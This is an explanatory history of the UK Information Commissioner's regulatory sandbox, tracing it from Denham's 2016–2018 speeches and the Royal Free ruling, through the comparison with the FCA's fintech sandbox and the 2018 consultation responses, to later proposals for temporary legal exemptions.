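# The Origins and 2019 Launch of the UK Information Commissioner's Regulatory Sandbox

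## Elizabeth Denham's ICO and the decision to build a sandbox

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's regulator for data protection and freedom of information, opened a regulatory sandbox in 2019. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator works with chosen organisations while they develop or test something new under agreed safeguards. The ICO's sandbox was free and gave selected organisations advice from ICO staff and some reassurance about enforcement while they developed new uses of personal data. The ICO borrowed the idea from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK financial regulator, which had opened its own sandbox in 2016. The ICO chose its first ten participants in July 2019, but its officials had been talking about a "safe space" for innovators since May 2017, less than a year into Elizabeth Denham's term as Information Commissioner.

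### The regulator and the new law

Denham moved from British Columbia to England in the summer of 2016 to begin a five-year term as Information Commissioner. She had already spent more than twelve years as a privacy and information regulator. The ICO is independent of government and covers every sector, so hospitals, police forces and start-ups all answer to it if they handle personal data. Personal data is information about a living person who can be identified from it, either directly or in combination with other information. The ICO publishes guidance and handles complaints, and it can audit organisations, order them to change their practices, and fine them.

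Denham (2016), in *Transparency, trust and progressive data protection*, put the ICO's maximum fine at half a million pounds. The EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applied in the UK from 25 May 2018 alongside the Data Protection Act 2018, raised it to £17 million or 4% of global turnover. Denham gave MPs these figures in January 2018, at the hearing published as the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Algorithms in decision-making* (2018). She also told them that the most important change was accountability, which required an organisation to identify the risks it created for other people, reduce them, and be able to show the regulator that it had done so.

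Two duties turn that principle into work for somebody. Data protection by design is the duty to build safeguards for personal data into a product from the start. A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is an analysis of what a project will do with people's data and what could go wrong for them, and the GDPR requires one before any processing that is likely to be high-risk. (The ICO had already been recommending both, as "privacy by design" and "privacy impact assessments".)

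Both duties apply early, while a product is still being developed. The committee's chair, Norman Lamb, asked Denham whether she would have to wait for a complaint before she could look at an assessment. She said no, because organisations building systems on high-risk or sensitive data "have to come to us". Article 36 of the GDPR is narrower than that answer suggests, as it requires an organisation to consult the regulator only where its assessment shows a high risk that it cannot reduce by its own measures. A company with a novel idea and a manageable risk could read guidance and ring a helpline, but had no duty to talk to the ICO before launch.

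### "Privacy and innovation"

Denham gave her first speech as Commissioner on 29 September 2016, at a London conference on the personal information economy. "It's not privacy or innovation – it's privacy and innovation", she told the audience. She argued that a business is in trouble if its customers suspect its methods, and that earning their trust gives it an advantage over its competitors. An ICO survey that year had found that only one in four UK adults trusted businesses with their personal data.

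Denham offered businesses fairly conventional help: guidance, a new chief technology adviser, partnerships with universities, and research into privacy by design. She left the burden with companies, telling them "the impetus is on you". She did not mention a sandbox or suggest that ICO staff might work alongside a company on a live project. But she did supply the premise for the kind of sandbox the ICO later built, which was that companies can build something new while obeying the law. If that is true, a regulator can help them by explaining the law and does not need to suspend it.

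Deputy Commissioner Rob Luke gave the first public sign of a more hands-on approach on 25 May 2017, a year before the GDPR was due to apply. He was speaking at an event held by techUK, the technology industry's trade body. Luke (2017), in *Will GDPR Change the World?*, opened by saying that the ICO could achieve its aims only in partnership with companies, public bodies and charities. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO issues Information Rights Strategic Plan*, he then announced that the ICO wanted to contribute to a "safe space" where companies could test their ideas, in recognition of "the circular rather than linear nature of the design process". Developers build, test and rebuild, so legal advice given only at the end comes too late to change much. The quoted parts of the speech do not include the word "sandbox".

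### The Royal Free ruling

Less than six weeks later, on 3 July 2017, the ICO published a ruling on a project where the legal thinking had come too late. The Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust had given the AI company Google DeepMind the records of around 1.6 million patients to test an alert system for acute kidney injury. The ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) announcement explains that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act because patients would not reasonably have expected their records to be used this way, and the trust had not adequately told them. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Could a timely PIA have helped save the Royal Free* (2017) adds that the trust had a deficient contract with DeepMind, had given no evidence of a legal basis for using the records without patients' consent, and had not shown that a safety test needed 1.6 million records.

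The timing of the trust's impact assessment is the part of the case most relevant to the sandbox. The trust carried it out only after DeepMind already had the data. In *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*, an ICO blog post published with the ruling, Denham called the shortcomings "avoidable". She told other trusts to do the assessment while planning a trial, and to get advice early from the ICO or other experts. Lewis Silkin's lawyers thought an assessment at the start might have flagged many of the faults while the trust could still fix them.

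The ICO's investigation took a year, and by then it could only remedy problems that had already occurred. It did not fine the trust. It asked the trust to sign an undertaking, a formal promise with no statutory force, to establish a proper legal basis for the project, set out how it would keep its duty of confidence to patients, complete an impact assessment and commission an audit. The main questions in the case were how many records a safety test needs and what patients should be told about it beforehand. ICO staff could have raised both with the trust before any records left the hospital.

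That is a good argument for earlier contact with innovators, but a limited one. A voluntary scheme reaches organisations that think to ask, and an organisation that leaves its impact assessment until after the data transfer is not an obvious applicant. Early advice would not have removed the legal difficulty either. Denham told MPs in January 2018 that there was "a challenge in UK law" over using identifiable patient data to test a tool before it becomes part of patients' care. She listed the options as anonymous or pseudonymous data, or some form of consent. An adviser involved from the start might have told the trust the same, and the trial would have been smaller or slower.

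### From a possibility to a plan

The ICO had an opportunity to announce a sandbox in September 2017, when it gave evidence to the House of Lords committee on AI, but its submission, *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, did not mention one. In it, the ICO discussed the Royal Free case, admitted that it would need to recruit more technical experts, and advised organisations to test AI systems on synthetic data or, failing that, on a small sample of live data. It also promised to publish a Technology Strategy "later in 2017", but missed that date.

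The ICO's earliest known public use of "sandbox" for its own plans came on 17 October 2017, nearly five months after Luke's "safe space", in a speech by Denham to the Institute of Directors, a business association. In *Institute of Directors Digital Summit*, Denham (2017) retold the Royal Free story and warned that retrofitting controls onto a finished project is expensive and slow. A few minutes later she said that her office was looking at how to build "a regulatory safe space or sandbox where companies can test their ideas". She did not say that the Royal Free case had led her to the idea, though listeners could have connected the two. Taylor (2018), one of the ICO's heads of assurance, wrote in *Your views will help us build our regulatory sandbox* in September 2018 that the office had been talking about its plans "for a year or so now", which best fits autumn 2017.

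The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a privacy think tank, was also thinking about how regulators should deal with companies. It published a paper on regulators' priorities and engagement on 10 October 2017, and CIPL (2018) cited that paper when the ICO asked for views on the sandbox a year later. The paper came out only a week before the speech, which left very little time for it to influence what Denham said.

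Denham's answers to MPs on 23 January 2018 helped move the ICO towards a sandbox. Asked about skills, she said that her staff would be auditing algorithms, which they had never done, and that she was looking at secondments and at help from academics and technology companies. She agreed that her worry was about resources rather than powers. A sandbox is one way to teach staff some of these skills, since they work with engineers who are still building a product and can explain it.

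The other statement came from Matt Hancock, then Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, who spoke that month at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In *Reimagining Policy-Making for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Hancock praised the FCA's sandbox and said, "Our Information Commissioner is adopting the same approach for big data". Denham had only been "looking at" the idea in October, but Hancock presented it as settled before the ICO had published the strategy that committed to it. He also described the FCA's scheme as letting businesses test products without meeting the usual compliance requirements, which would have led his audience to expect something similar for data. But when the ICO opened its consultation in September 2018, it wrote that participants "won't be exempt from complying with data protection law" (ICO, 2018).

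### The Technology Strategy and its eighth goal

The ICO's *Technology Strategy 2018-2021* (2018) was the office's first. It was out by 7 March 2018, the date of Out-Law's *Data protection watchdog promises regulatory sandbox for digital innovations* (2018), a legal news report in which the strategy is "recently published". The law firm CMS summarises the eight goals, which come to this:

1. Educate ICO staff about technology.
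2. Give organisations guidance on data protection risks.
3. Tell the public about the risks that technology creates.
4. Support research into risks and solutions, partly through grants.
5. Recruit and keep staff with technical expertise.
6. Set up partnerships to exchange knowledge, including fellowships for post-doctoral experts.
7. Work with regulators and networks abroad.
8. Engage with organisations to understand and explore innovative technology.

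The sandbox comes under the eighth. "We will establish a 'regulatory sandbox'", the ICO wrote, in a passage quoted in the marketing trade body DMA's *ICO attempts to keep up by proposing a regulatory sandbox*. The sandbox would draw on the process the FCA had developed. According to further wording quoted by Out-Law, organisations would be able to "develop innovative digital products and services, whilst engaging with the regulator", with appropriate safeguards in place, and the ICO would provide "advice on mitigating risks and data protection by design". The quoted wording commits the ICO to giving advice but does not cover who could apply, how many places there would be, or what would happen if a participant accidentally broke the law. The ICO said it would consult organisations during 2018.

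For 2018-19 the ICO also named three priority areas: cyber security; AI, big data and machine learning; and web and cross-device tracking. It said it chose AI because of the technology's ability to "intrude into private life" and affect behaviour. As worded, the sandbox promise covered digital products in general, so a project could fall within it without involving any of the three priorities.

In its consultation notice, the ICO traced the sandbox to the Technology Strategy, but at least one commentator has credited the promise to the ICO's *Information Rights Strategic Plan 2017-2021* (2017). The two documents are easy to confuse because they have similar titles and run to the same year. The ICO published the plan in May 2017 for the whole office. LexBlog lists its five goals: public trust, better practice by organisations, international influence, staying relevant as technology evolves,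 and enforcement. The plan therefore has no goal 8. The Technology Strategy followed about ten months later to support the plan, and mostly concerns the fourth of those goals.

### Why the ICO wanted one

Denham's most frequently stated motive was public trust, which was the theme of her first speech and the first goal of the 2017 plan. *Setting the Right Goals, in the Right Order* (2017), a commentary from the Society for Computers and Law, criticised the plan, arguing that some public scepticism about data is healthy, since trust "is what leads to clicking your privacy away", and that enforcement should have been the first goal instead of the last. The objection also applies to a sandbox. If the scheme made people more confident in new products without improving the products, it would leave them worse off. Denham's position was that confidence had to follow from better practice, which is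 presumably why the strategy's promise is about safeguards and design.

Denham was just as open about the ICO's need to keep up. In her foreword to the strategy, she noted that new technologies were now driving the most significant data protection risks. IT Pro's *UK data watchdog draws up plans for 'data protection by design'* quotes her as writing that the ICO would fail to deliver what the public expects unless "staying relevant" became a core part of its goals. Goal 8 can therefore be read as being as much about the regulator's own learning as about companies' products.

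Support for innovation is also a stated motive, but here the ICO's own aims are hard to separate from what the government wanted of it. Arnold (2020), in *Capacity and Capability Plan*, a paper for the ICO's management board, records that from 29 March 2017 the office had a statutory duty to have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth. On 17 April 2017 the government published the ICO's *Innovation plan* (2017), one of a series in which regulators had to show how their approach supported innovation, following a commitment in the government's productivity plan. Luke gave the "safe space" speech five weeks later. Hancock then called for "innovation friendly regulation" at Davos and advertised a Regulators' Pioneer Fund to encourage it. A later ICO project report (2020) explains that the business department had set up the fund to give pioneering businesses the confidence to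 invest and innovate.

The government pressure was real, but its effect on the decision to build a sandbox is an inference. None of these documents shows a minister asking the ICO for one. Arnold connects the growth duty with a "range of new services" to support innovation, but he was writing three years later and does not name the sandbox in that passage. In a 2016 speech, six months before the duty took effect, Denham argued that privacy and innovation belong together and rejected a data protection regime that would appeal to business by being "overly lax". Most likely, the government's agenda made a sandbox easier to justify, and Denham would have wanted something like it anyway.

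## The Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox and what the ICO could copy

The Technology Strategy promised a sandbox that would draw on the FCA's process. Much of that process depended on the FCA's powers to decide who may trade in financial services and to relax its own rules, which the ICO lacked. The ICO could copy the close supervision, the advice and some of the reassurance about enforcement.

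### How the FCA's scheme worked

A report by the government's science office recommended a regulatory sandbox for financial technology, and in the March 2015 Budget the Chancellor gave the FCA the job of developing one, according to the UK government's *Case study* on that report. In November 2015 the FCA published its plan in *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), which also covered options that would need new legislation. The FCA says applications opened in June 2016, but JD Supra's *Launch of FCA sandbox* gave the date as 9 May.

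Firms applied to join one of two cohorts a year, each with a six-month testing period. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*, published in October 2017, lists five entry conditions. A firm had to carry out or support financial services business in the UK, and its idea had to be genuinely innovative, offer an identifiable benefit to consumers, need sandbox testing and be ready to test. The firm then agreed a trial with the FCA and supplied the product to a limited number of real customers for a limited time.

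Sandbox tests involve real customers, who can lose money. *Built on sand?* (2015), a commentary by the law firm RPC, lists the FCA's four options for protecting them. The FCA could rely on customers' informed consent, set disclosure and compensation terms case by case, leave the usual complaints and compensation schemes in place, or make firms promise to cover losses and prove they had the capital to do so. In the first two cohorts, the FCA tailored the safeguards to each test, including extra capital, penetration testing (in which specialists try to break into a system) and a qualified adviser's review of automated investment advice.

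The FCA had four tools for making a trial possible:

1. Restricted authorisation lets a new firm test its product and do nothing else. A business needs authorisation before it can give investment advice, for example, and commits a crime if it trades without it. JD Supra describes the restricted version as quicker and easier to get than the ordinary kind.
2. Individual guidance tells a firm how the FCA interprets the rules for its particular test.
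3. A waiver removes or modifies a rule that would otherwise get in the way of the test. The FCA can waive only its own rules, and has no power over Acts of Parliament.
4. A no-enforcement-action letter assures a firm that the FCA will not penalise it later for the activities in the test. The FCA's *Project Innovate celebrates first anniversary with plans for 'regulatory sandbox'* proposed this kind of comfort for firms that already had authorisation.

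The 2015 plan also included an umbrella company. Out-Law reported that the company would take on start-ups as its representatives, so they would not need to make their own applications.

The FCA received 146 applications for the first two cohorts and accepted 50, of which 41 went on to testing, according to the FCA's *Financial Conduct Authority outlines lessons learned*. CMS Law-Now's *FCA regulatory sandbox lessons learned from the first year in operation* adds that 90% of the firms that completed testing in the first cohort were continuing towards a wider launch, and that most firms with restricted authorisation later became fully authorised. But the FCA chose these firms partly because they were ready to test, and these figures alone don't show how many would have succeeded without a sandbox. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA outlines lessons learned in year one of its regulatory sandbox* (2017)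 reports that small start-ups in particular found it hard to become authorised as insurers or as multilateral trading facilities, which are platforms where investors trade with one another.

### Which tools a data protection regulator had

CIPL's *Response to the ICO call for views on creating a "Regulatory Sandbox"* (2018) compares the FCA's tools with the ICO's powers, and CIPL's *Regulatory Sandboxes in Data Protection* (2019) extends the analysis to data protection authorities in general. CIPL is part of the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, and the firm and member companies (65 at the time of the first paper, 74 by the second) fund it. Those companies stood to gain from a lenient sandbox, so CIPL's concessions about what the ICO could not do are more credible than its optimism about how far the ICO could stretch its discretion.

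The ICO could not copy the FCA's restricted authorisation, because organisations do not need an ICO licence to process personal data. Most organisations that process personal data pay the ICO an annual fee, but the fee does not depend on the ICO approving what they do. The ICO's sandbox therefore lacked the FCA scheme's main attraction for a start-up, which was legal entry to a market. An organisation would join only if it was unsure about the law or wanted the credibility.

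The ICO could not offer waivers either, because its rules came from the GDPR and an Act of Parliament, whereas the FCA writes much of the rulebook it enforces. CIPL accepted that the ICO "cannot grant exemptions" and told it that participants should not expect any.

CIPL was less categorical about no-enforcement letters, writing that the ICO could not "easily" use them. The GDPR requires regulators to enforce the law and handle individuals' complaints, so a blanket promise not to act would be hard to defend. But it lets them decide when to fine and when to advise, which CIPL thought gave the ICO "considerable scope". In 2019 the ICO used some of that discretion, promising participants that it would take no immediate action over inadvertent breaches. The promise fell well short of immunity, and a later version of the ICO's *Sandbox terms and conditions* warns that being in the sandbox "will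 not prevent legal or regulatory action".

Even an unconditional promise would have bound only the ICO. The GDPR gives individuals a right to seek compensation in court, and CIPL accepted in its 2019 paper that suspending such liability "would not be practicable". CIPL added that the threat of claims would be a "rational constraint" on experiments. That is plausible for a company with money to lose, although people can sue only over breaches they find out about. The FCA's letters had the same limit, since they covered action by the FCA but not claims by customers.

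The ICO could copy the remaining tool, individual guidance, almost whole. In its scheme this became the informal steer, non-binding advice from staff on how the law was likely to apply. The later terms state that the ICO's views do not bind any court and that its advice is not an endorsement. Such advice may still be more useful in data protection than in finance, because data protection law relies heavily on broad principles. CIPL's example of the uncertainty is the question "will this processing be fair?", which a start-up cannot answer from a rulebook.

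The two regulators' sandboxes also had different aims. The FCA set up its scheme to promote competition in consumers' interests. *The Information Commissioner's response to the Financial Conduct Authority's call for input* (August 2019) describes the main function of the ICO's sandbox as helping organisations comply with the law "rather than assisting products to market".

### Impact assessments and prior consultation

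A trial on real people's data is itself processing, so a high-risk trial needs a DPIA first. CIPL said in 2018 that a DPIA is arguably not meant for a genuine experiment, even one with live data, so supervised testing could come before the assessment and sometimes replace it. In its 2019 paper, it added that a DPIA should never be a condition of entry.

This is the weakest part of CIPL's analysis. The GDPR has no exception for experiments, and Denham had criticised this same sequence in the Royal Free case, in a passage that both CIPL papers quote. The 2018 paper also quotes the ICO's enforcement policy, under which a breach involving novel technology could attract attention "at the upper end of the scale" if the organisation had not done a full DPIA.

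A more modest version of the argument works. An organisation can enter a sandbox without a finished DPIA as long as it completes one before using live data. Design discussions and tests on synthetic data need no personal information, and they help the organisation describe the risks accurately. It can revise the assessment after the trial, as CIPL also suggests. The ICO seems to have considered the assessment the organisation's responsibility. When the FCA consulted on a joint sandbox for several regulators, the ICO asked how such a scheme would ensure that applicants had completed their DPIAs, so that its staff would not have to give "basic advice".

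CIPL rightly treats prior consultation as the nearest thing in data protection law to the FCA's authorisation process. An organisation must consult the regulator before it starts any processing that would remain high-risk despite safeguards. The regulator normally has eight weeks to give written advice, which it can extend by six, and it can forbid the processing. Joining a sandbox did not remove this duty. CIPL expected many sandbox projects to be high-risk. It expected some to remain so even after safeguards, and these would still have needed formal consultation. In other cases, ICO staff might help a participant reduce the risk enough that the duty no longer applied.

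### One product in both schemes

Suppose a start-up builds an app that reads customers' bank transactions and recommends investments, and wants to test it with 300 people for six months.

The start-up needs authorisation under financial law to run even this small trial. It applies to the FCA's sandbox and receives a restricted authorisation covering the 300 customers. FCA staff explain how the rules on investment advice apply to an automated recommendation, and they might waive an FCA rule that makes little sense for such a small test. A qualified adviser checks the recommendations. If the trial goes well, the start-up applies for full authorisation.

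The start-up doesn't need permission for the trial under data protection law, but the law's requirements are harder to work out. A payment to a clinic, a trade union or a mosque can reveal a customer's health, union membership or religion, all of which the GDPR protects more strictly than ordinary data. Bank statements also name people who never signed up for the app. In the ICO's sandbox, staff might ask whether the app needs to know who received each payment or only a spending category, and what the start-up plans to tell its customers. The start-up writes its DPIA, changes the design and then runs the trial. All its legal duties apply throughout, and an unhappy customer can complain to the ICO or sue.

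The start-up would have to satisfy both regulators. The FCA's real tests raised similar questions. In one, a large firm and a fintech company shared data and used customers' transactions to help those customers save more. In another, a financial adviser used a risk profile that drew on facial recognition. One benefit of a data protection sandbox listed in CIPL's 2019 paper is that other regulators would be less likely to reach "unhelpful conclusions" about privacy in their own schemes.

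### The Regulators' Pioneer Fund and the privacy hub

The ICO set up a separate team for products like this one with money from the Regulators' Pioneer Fund, which Hancock had advertised at Davos. The government fund began in 2018 and was supporting 15 projects by June 2019, according to FE News' *Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2019), which reproduces a government announcement. The government said the fund built on the FCA's sandbox. Its awards included up to £1 million for the Civil Aviation Authority, partly for work on flying taxis, and nearly £700,000 for the Solicitors Regulation Authority to support AI in legal services.

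The ICO's award paid for the Regulators' Business Innovation and Privacy Hub. The hub gave data protection advice to businesses that other regulators were already helping, whereas the sandbox took on its own participants. The ICO first planned for the hub to work only with regulators that had also won money from the fund, but widened this to any regulator with a sandbox or innovation service. In July 2019 the hub supported an FCA event on data sharing and financial crime, and by the end of August it was about to start work with the FCA's sandbox.

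The ICO was wary of going further and merging the schemes. In its reply to the FCA's consultation, it asked which regulator would lead a joint sandbox, in what order they would give advice, and how they would reconcile their different appetites for risk. It suggested instead a shared gateway that would direct each business to the right regulators. It did see a case for earlier cooperation, citing the Royal Free project, where joint oversight might have clarified how data protection law fitted with the duty of confidence to patients.

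### Singapore and the claim to be first

The UK government calls the FCA's scheme the world's first regulatory sandbox. Singapore announced a sandbox for data protection before the ICO did. In July 2017 its communications minister, Yaacob Ibrahim, said in a speech quoted by CIPL that the country's Personal Data Protection Commission was prepared to create sandboxes with companies that had good accountability practices. The sandboxes would show how proposed changes to the data protection law worked before the government amended it. Denham first used the word "sandbox" for the ICO's plans three months after the speech. The Singapore commission also published a guide to data sharing in 2017 that explained how its sandbox would work.

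It is less clear when Singapore put the plan into practice. CIPL's 2019 paper states that the commission used the sandbox in 2018 to test possible changes to the law, but its source is the minister's speech from the year before, which can show only an intention. Singapore therefore announced its plan before the ICO did and quite possibly had a working scheme earlier too, so it is unsafe to call the ICO's sandbox the first without qualification.

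A claim limited to countries under the GDPR is better supported. CIPL's March 2019 survey mentions a Finnish government report that suggested a sandbox for data sharing, and Maltese legislation that prepared for a sandbox to test AI. It lists no other data protection authority running a sandbox under the GDPR. The survey may have missed one, but CIPL was following the subject closely and expected other authorities to watch the ICO's pilot.

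### Exemptions from data protection law

Singapore wanted to use its sandbox to try out new law, which the ICO could not do in 2019. The ICO has since explored getting a similar power. Duball reported in *New ICO regulatory commitments aim to support economic progress* that the ICO's commitments to the government in March 2025 included piloting a new sandbox regime. In a letter to the Prime Minister and two other ministers on 30 January 2026, the ICO (2026) described the aim as a "time-limited derogation from specific regulatory requirements", meaning that certain rules would not apply to a business for a limited time while it tested an idea. The government's Regulatory Innovation Office was paying for the design work.

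The letter also stated that data protection rules do not currently permit "real-world testing" of emerging technologies. This is too broad if read literally, because an organisation can test on real people's data if it complies with the law. In July, the ICO more precisely described the limit as one on using live data in cases that "push the boundaries of the data protection principles" (quoted in UKTN's *ICO explores new data protection sandbox*, 2026).

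In conclusions published on 30 July 2026, the ICO found that a sandbox with temporary exemptions was feasible but would need primary legislation, along with safeguards for individuals' rights and the ICO's own independence (MLex, *Sandbox to test AI uses is only feasible with new legislation*, 2026). The ICO estimated demand at about 36 organisations through 2040 (Figueiredo, *UK data-law exemptions for AI could bring significant benefits, regulator says*, 2026). That would be fewer than three a year if the scheme opened in 2027, whereas the FCA accepted 50 firms in its first two cohorts. The ICO still thought the benefits could be significant, so its case depends on a few very valuable projects.

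The decision belongs to the government, which is planning wider powers of the same kind. The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), guidance published on 8 July, says a Regulating for Growth Bill would let ministers temporarily modify or switch off legislation for approved businesses, and make the change permanent if the tests went well. It contrasts this with an "advisory sandbox", such as the one the ICO opened in 2019, which offers guidance within existing rules. HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) promised on 7 September that the powers would be ready to use in 2027. The Treasury's examples were medical treatments, delivery robots, defence technology and autonomous vessels, and did not include data protection law.

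A new body, the Information Commission, replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) confirms that the regulator's powers did not change, so it still cannot exempt a sandbox participant from the law.

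## The consultation of September 2018 to March 2019

When the ICO opened its consultation in September 2018, it had already ruled out exemptions from data protection law, but it had not decided who could join the sandbox, what help participants would get, or what it would do if a project turned out to break the law.

### The call for views

The ICO described the first stage as both a "call for views" and a "call for evidence". It had opened by 11 September 2018, when Bloomberg Law published *U.K. Seeks Comment on Data Innovation Regulatory Sandbox*, and it closed on 12 October. According to Out-Law's *Data watchdog seeks views on regulatory sandbox*, the ICO planned to consult formally on a detailed proposal later that year.

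The law-firm blog Inside Privacy listed the main survey questions. The ICO asked whether the GDPR, UK legislation or its own way of regulating was holding back new products. It also asked which technologies or sectors the sandbox should concentrate on, how long projects should take, how to manage demand for places, and how to fund the scheme. In a blog post on 27 September, Taylor also asked at what stage of design and development a sandbox would be most useful.

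The survey suggested several mechanisms, some much more ambitious than others. Advice and informal steers would commit the ICO to very little. The survey also suggested adapted guidance, "letters of comfort" and "negative confirmation", in which the ICO would state that it had seen nothing to indicate that a product would breach the law. Such a confirmation comes close to clearing a product for launch, and would embarrass the ICO if a breach came to light later.

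The ICO was "particularly interested" in evidence from organisations developing new uses of personal data. Taylor invited replies from almost every sector, including health, education, finance, retail, local government and the police. He had already heard from law firms, charities, digital start-ups and people interested in data rights. Anyone could reply, but most of the questions were aimed at respondents with something to build.

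The ICO received 65 responses and published its analysis in November. It described the responses as "overwhelmingly positive", as Chiavetta reported in *New ICO project aims to facilitate privacy and innovation*. Respondents most often named access to the ICO's resources as the benefit of a sandbox, and advice and guidance as the mechanism they wanted. Some asked for advice from the first idea through to testing. Others suggested early workshops with development teams, or step-by-step walkthroughs of what an organisation planned to do with people's data.

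The consultation responses are weak evidence that the public wanted a sandbox, because the respondents chose themselves and many stood to get free advice from the regulator that could fine them. Hogan Lovells' *The UK ICO's Regulatory Sandbox points to a future of pro-active engagement* rightly limits its finding of "considerable appetite" to the commercial organisations that responded. The responses are a better guide to the kind of help organisations wanted, although the ICO had influenced those answers by ruling out exemptions in advance.

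### What CIPL and medConfidential wanted

CIPL, the business-funded think tank, sent its submission the day before the deadline. Its main concern was that a company might suffer for being frank with the ICO. CIPL (2018) asked the ICO to use information from the sandbox for enforcement only in "exceptional circumstances", such as deception. It also asked the ICO to take no action if a test revealed a breach and the company fixed it before the main launch, and to give "some benefit of the doubt" where it was genuinely unclear whether a test complied with the law. CIPL wanted "a degree of regulatory relaxation", but said it did not want the ICO to tolerate obvious or serious breaches.

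The case for this is that a regulator learns little from participants who hide their difficulties. The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox beta review* (2021) later gave this some support, noting that the most candid participants appeared to gain the most useful insights. However, a company could bring in a problem it already knew about and gain protection by disclosing it. CIPL's exception for deception would not apply, since the company would have been honest. The ICO would have to rely on the exclusion for serious breaches, and CIPL did not explain which breaches would count as serious.

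CIPL also worried that competitors might learn about a new product from even a headline description. It wanted strong assurances of confidentiality and regular reminders that ICO staff commit a crime if they disclose commercially confidential information. It asked the ICO to consider early on how freedom of information law, which lets anyone request documents from a public body, would apply to sandbox material. CIPL was partly guessing at companies' concerns here, as it had not had time to survey its members fully.

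Its best example was Google Street View, which it described as an "informal Sandbox". In July 2008, after a series of discussions, Google assured the ICO that it would blur faces and number plates. Google agreed to this before launching the service in the UK, and the public got a better product. The ICO ruled in April 2009 that the service should not be stopped. But Google did this without a formal sandbox, which would make more difference to a small company that could not expect such discussions with the regulator.

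medConfidential, which campaigns for the confidentiality of health records, sent the ICO a much shorter paper in September. It wanted the sandbox to admit only organisations whose handling of data was already "unquestionably high". People would be able to refuse the use of their data, and an organisation that could not honour a refusal would be disqualified. Participants would have to treat anonymised data exactly like the personal data it came from.

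medConfidential also wanted a public register of every project that applied, including the unsuccessful ones. The register would contain what each applicant wanted to do, the documents it submitted and the results of its experiment. The model was the existing regime for public bodies that share data under the Digital Economy Act 2017. Without safeguards like these, medConfidential feared, the ICO would create an "escape route" from the law for "fraudsters and charlatans". It backed this up with a reference to the penalty against Pharmacy2U, an online pharmacy.

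Some of this rests on a misunderstanding, because medConfidential wrote of organisations having their obligations "potentially set aside for an experiment", which the ICO was not offering. The worry was still reasonable. CIPL was asking for lenient enforcement, and a patient whose data has been misused may not care whether the hospital was exempt from the law or only from a penalty.

The demand for consent went too far. Consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data under the GDPR, and a rule that everyone can opt out would exclude, for example, fraud detection systems, because fraudsters would opt out. The register was a better idea, because outsiders need something like it to judge whom the ICO admits and turns away.

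The two groups agreed that good existing practice should count in an applicant's favour, but disagreed about organisations already in trouble with the ICO. CIPL thought the ICO might sometimes propose the sandbox as an alternative to enforcement, for instance where it and a company genuinely disagreed about what the law required. medConfidential objected to the ordinary data handling of those "who usually find themselves on the receiving end of an ICO investigation". It reserved judgment on whether the sandbox was a good idea until it could see the final scheme.

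### The ICO's reply

The ICO's November analysis included its own comments on each part of the survey. The ICO planned to open the sandbox for a year-long trial sometime in the financial year beginning 1 April 2019, according to Out-Law's *'Sandbox' advice could inform GDPR codes of conduct, says ICO*. The trial would be free, but the ICO did not rule out charging later.

The sandbox would be open to organisations of any size, in any sector, and to all types of innovation, as CIPL had asked. The ICO also planned to encourage applications addressing the data protection problems respondents had described as most important for innovation, as Wiggin's *Information Commissioner's Office publishes analysis of initial responses to its regulatory sandbox* (2018) explains.

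The broad scope was probably not a change of plan, although Inside Privacy had reported during the consultation that the sandbox would focus on AI. The Technology Strategy had not tied the sandbox to AI, and the ICO had asked in its survey which technologies to focus on. Inside Privacy may have combined the strategy's promise of a sandbox with its separate list of priorities, which included AI. When Chiavetta interviewed Taylor after the reply, Taylor mentioned AI alongside biometrics, cloud-based products and the internet of things.

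**Entry criteria.** Wiggin gives the three criteria as innovation, public benefit and "fitness to participate". Out-Law describes the last of these as having a robust accountability framework for personal data, and the second as a material benefit to "data subjects", the people whose data the project uses. The difference in wording matters for some projects. A police database might benefit the public without benefiting the people in it. CIPL had asked for clear criteria and suggested similar ones. medConfidential got a test of an applicant's data handling, but "robust" is a lower standard than "unquestionably high", and the ICO had yet to define it. (The ICO revised the criteria again before the launch.)

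Each participant would agree a bespoke plan with the ICO, with its own objectives and timescale, and choose from a list of kinds of help. This almost exactly matched the most popular request in the survey. CIPL had also warned against "one-size-fits-all" rules.

The ICO would allow tests on real people's data "if risks can be effectively mitigated". This met CIPL's request, since CIPL had included such tests in its definition of a sandbox. The ICO did not adopt the universal right of refusal that medConfidential had sought. Whether a project needed consent would depend on the ordinary law.

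The ICO did "not envisage the sandbox being a place to relax requirements". It was directly answering medConfidential's fear of an escape route from compliance, and refusing the relaxation CIPL had wanted. This left open CIPL's narrower request about enforcement, where the ICO still had discretion. The ICO promised to clarify how the sandbox would relate to its other powers, and Wiggin reported that the ICO was still exploring whether "letters of comfort" were feasible.

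Participants would get no badge, certification or "positive assurances". A company could put an ICO badge on its website, and customers would take it as approval of everything the company did with their data. But Taylor had suggested in September that reassurance for customers might be one benefit of taking part, and the ICO did not want to give that up completely. It was considering letters that simply acknowledged an organisation's entry and exit, which a company could still show to customers.

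Unlike some sandboxes, the ICO's would not supply test environments, dummy data or software. Taylor told Chiavetta that the ICO would offer "resources and expertise" instead, which fitted what most respondents wanted. This was less helpful to a start-up that needed realistic artificial data to avoid testing on real people, because it would have to make or buy that data.

The ICO promised to protect commercial secrets while meeting its duties under freedom of information law. This gave CIPL much of what it had asked for, but did not guarantee that a document would stay secret. Hogan Lovells later reported that the ICO would publish participants' identities and a brief description of each project, and the ICO eventually published a report on each participant's time in the sandbox. The public therefore learned a fair amount about the participants, but medConfidential's register, which was not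 in the plan, would also have covered unsuccessful applicants and the documents behind each application.

**Intake.** The FCA admitted firms in cohorts, but the ICO preferred an "always open" scheme. CIPL had wanted fast decisions, which a rolling intake makes easier, but it had also praised the FCA's cohorts for making clear who was in the sandbox. The ICO still ran the trial with a single cohort, and moved to a rolling intake afterwards.

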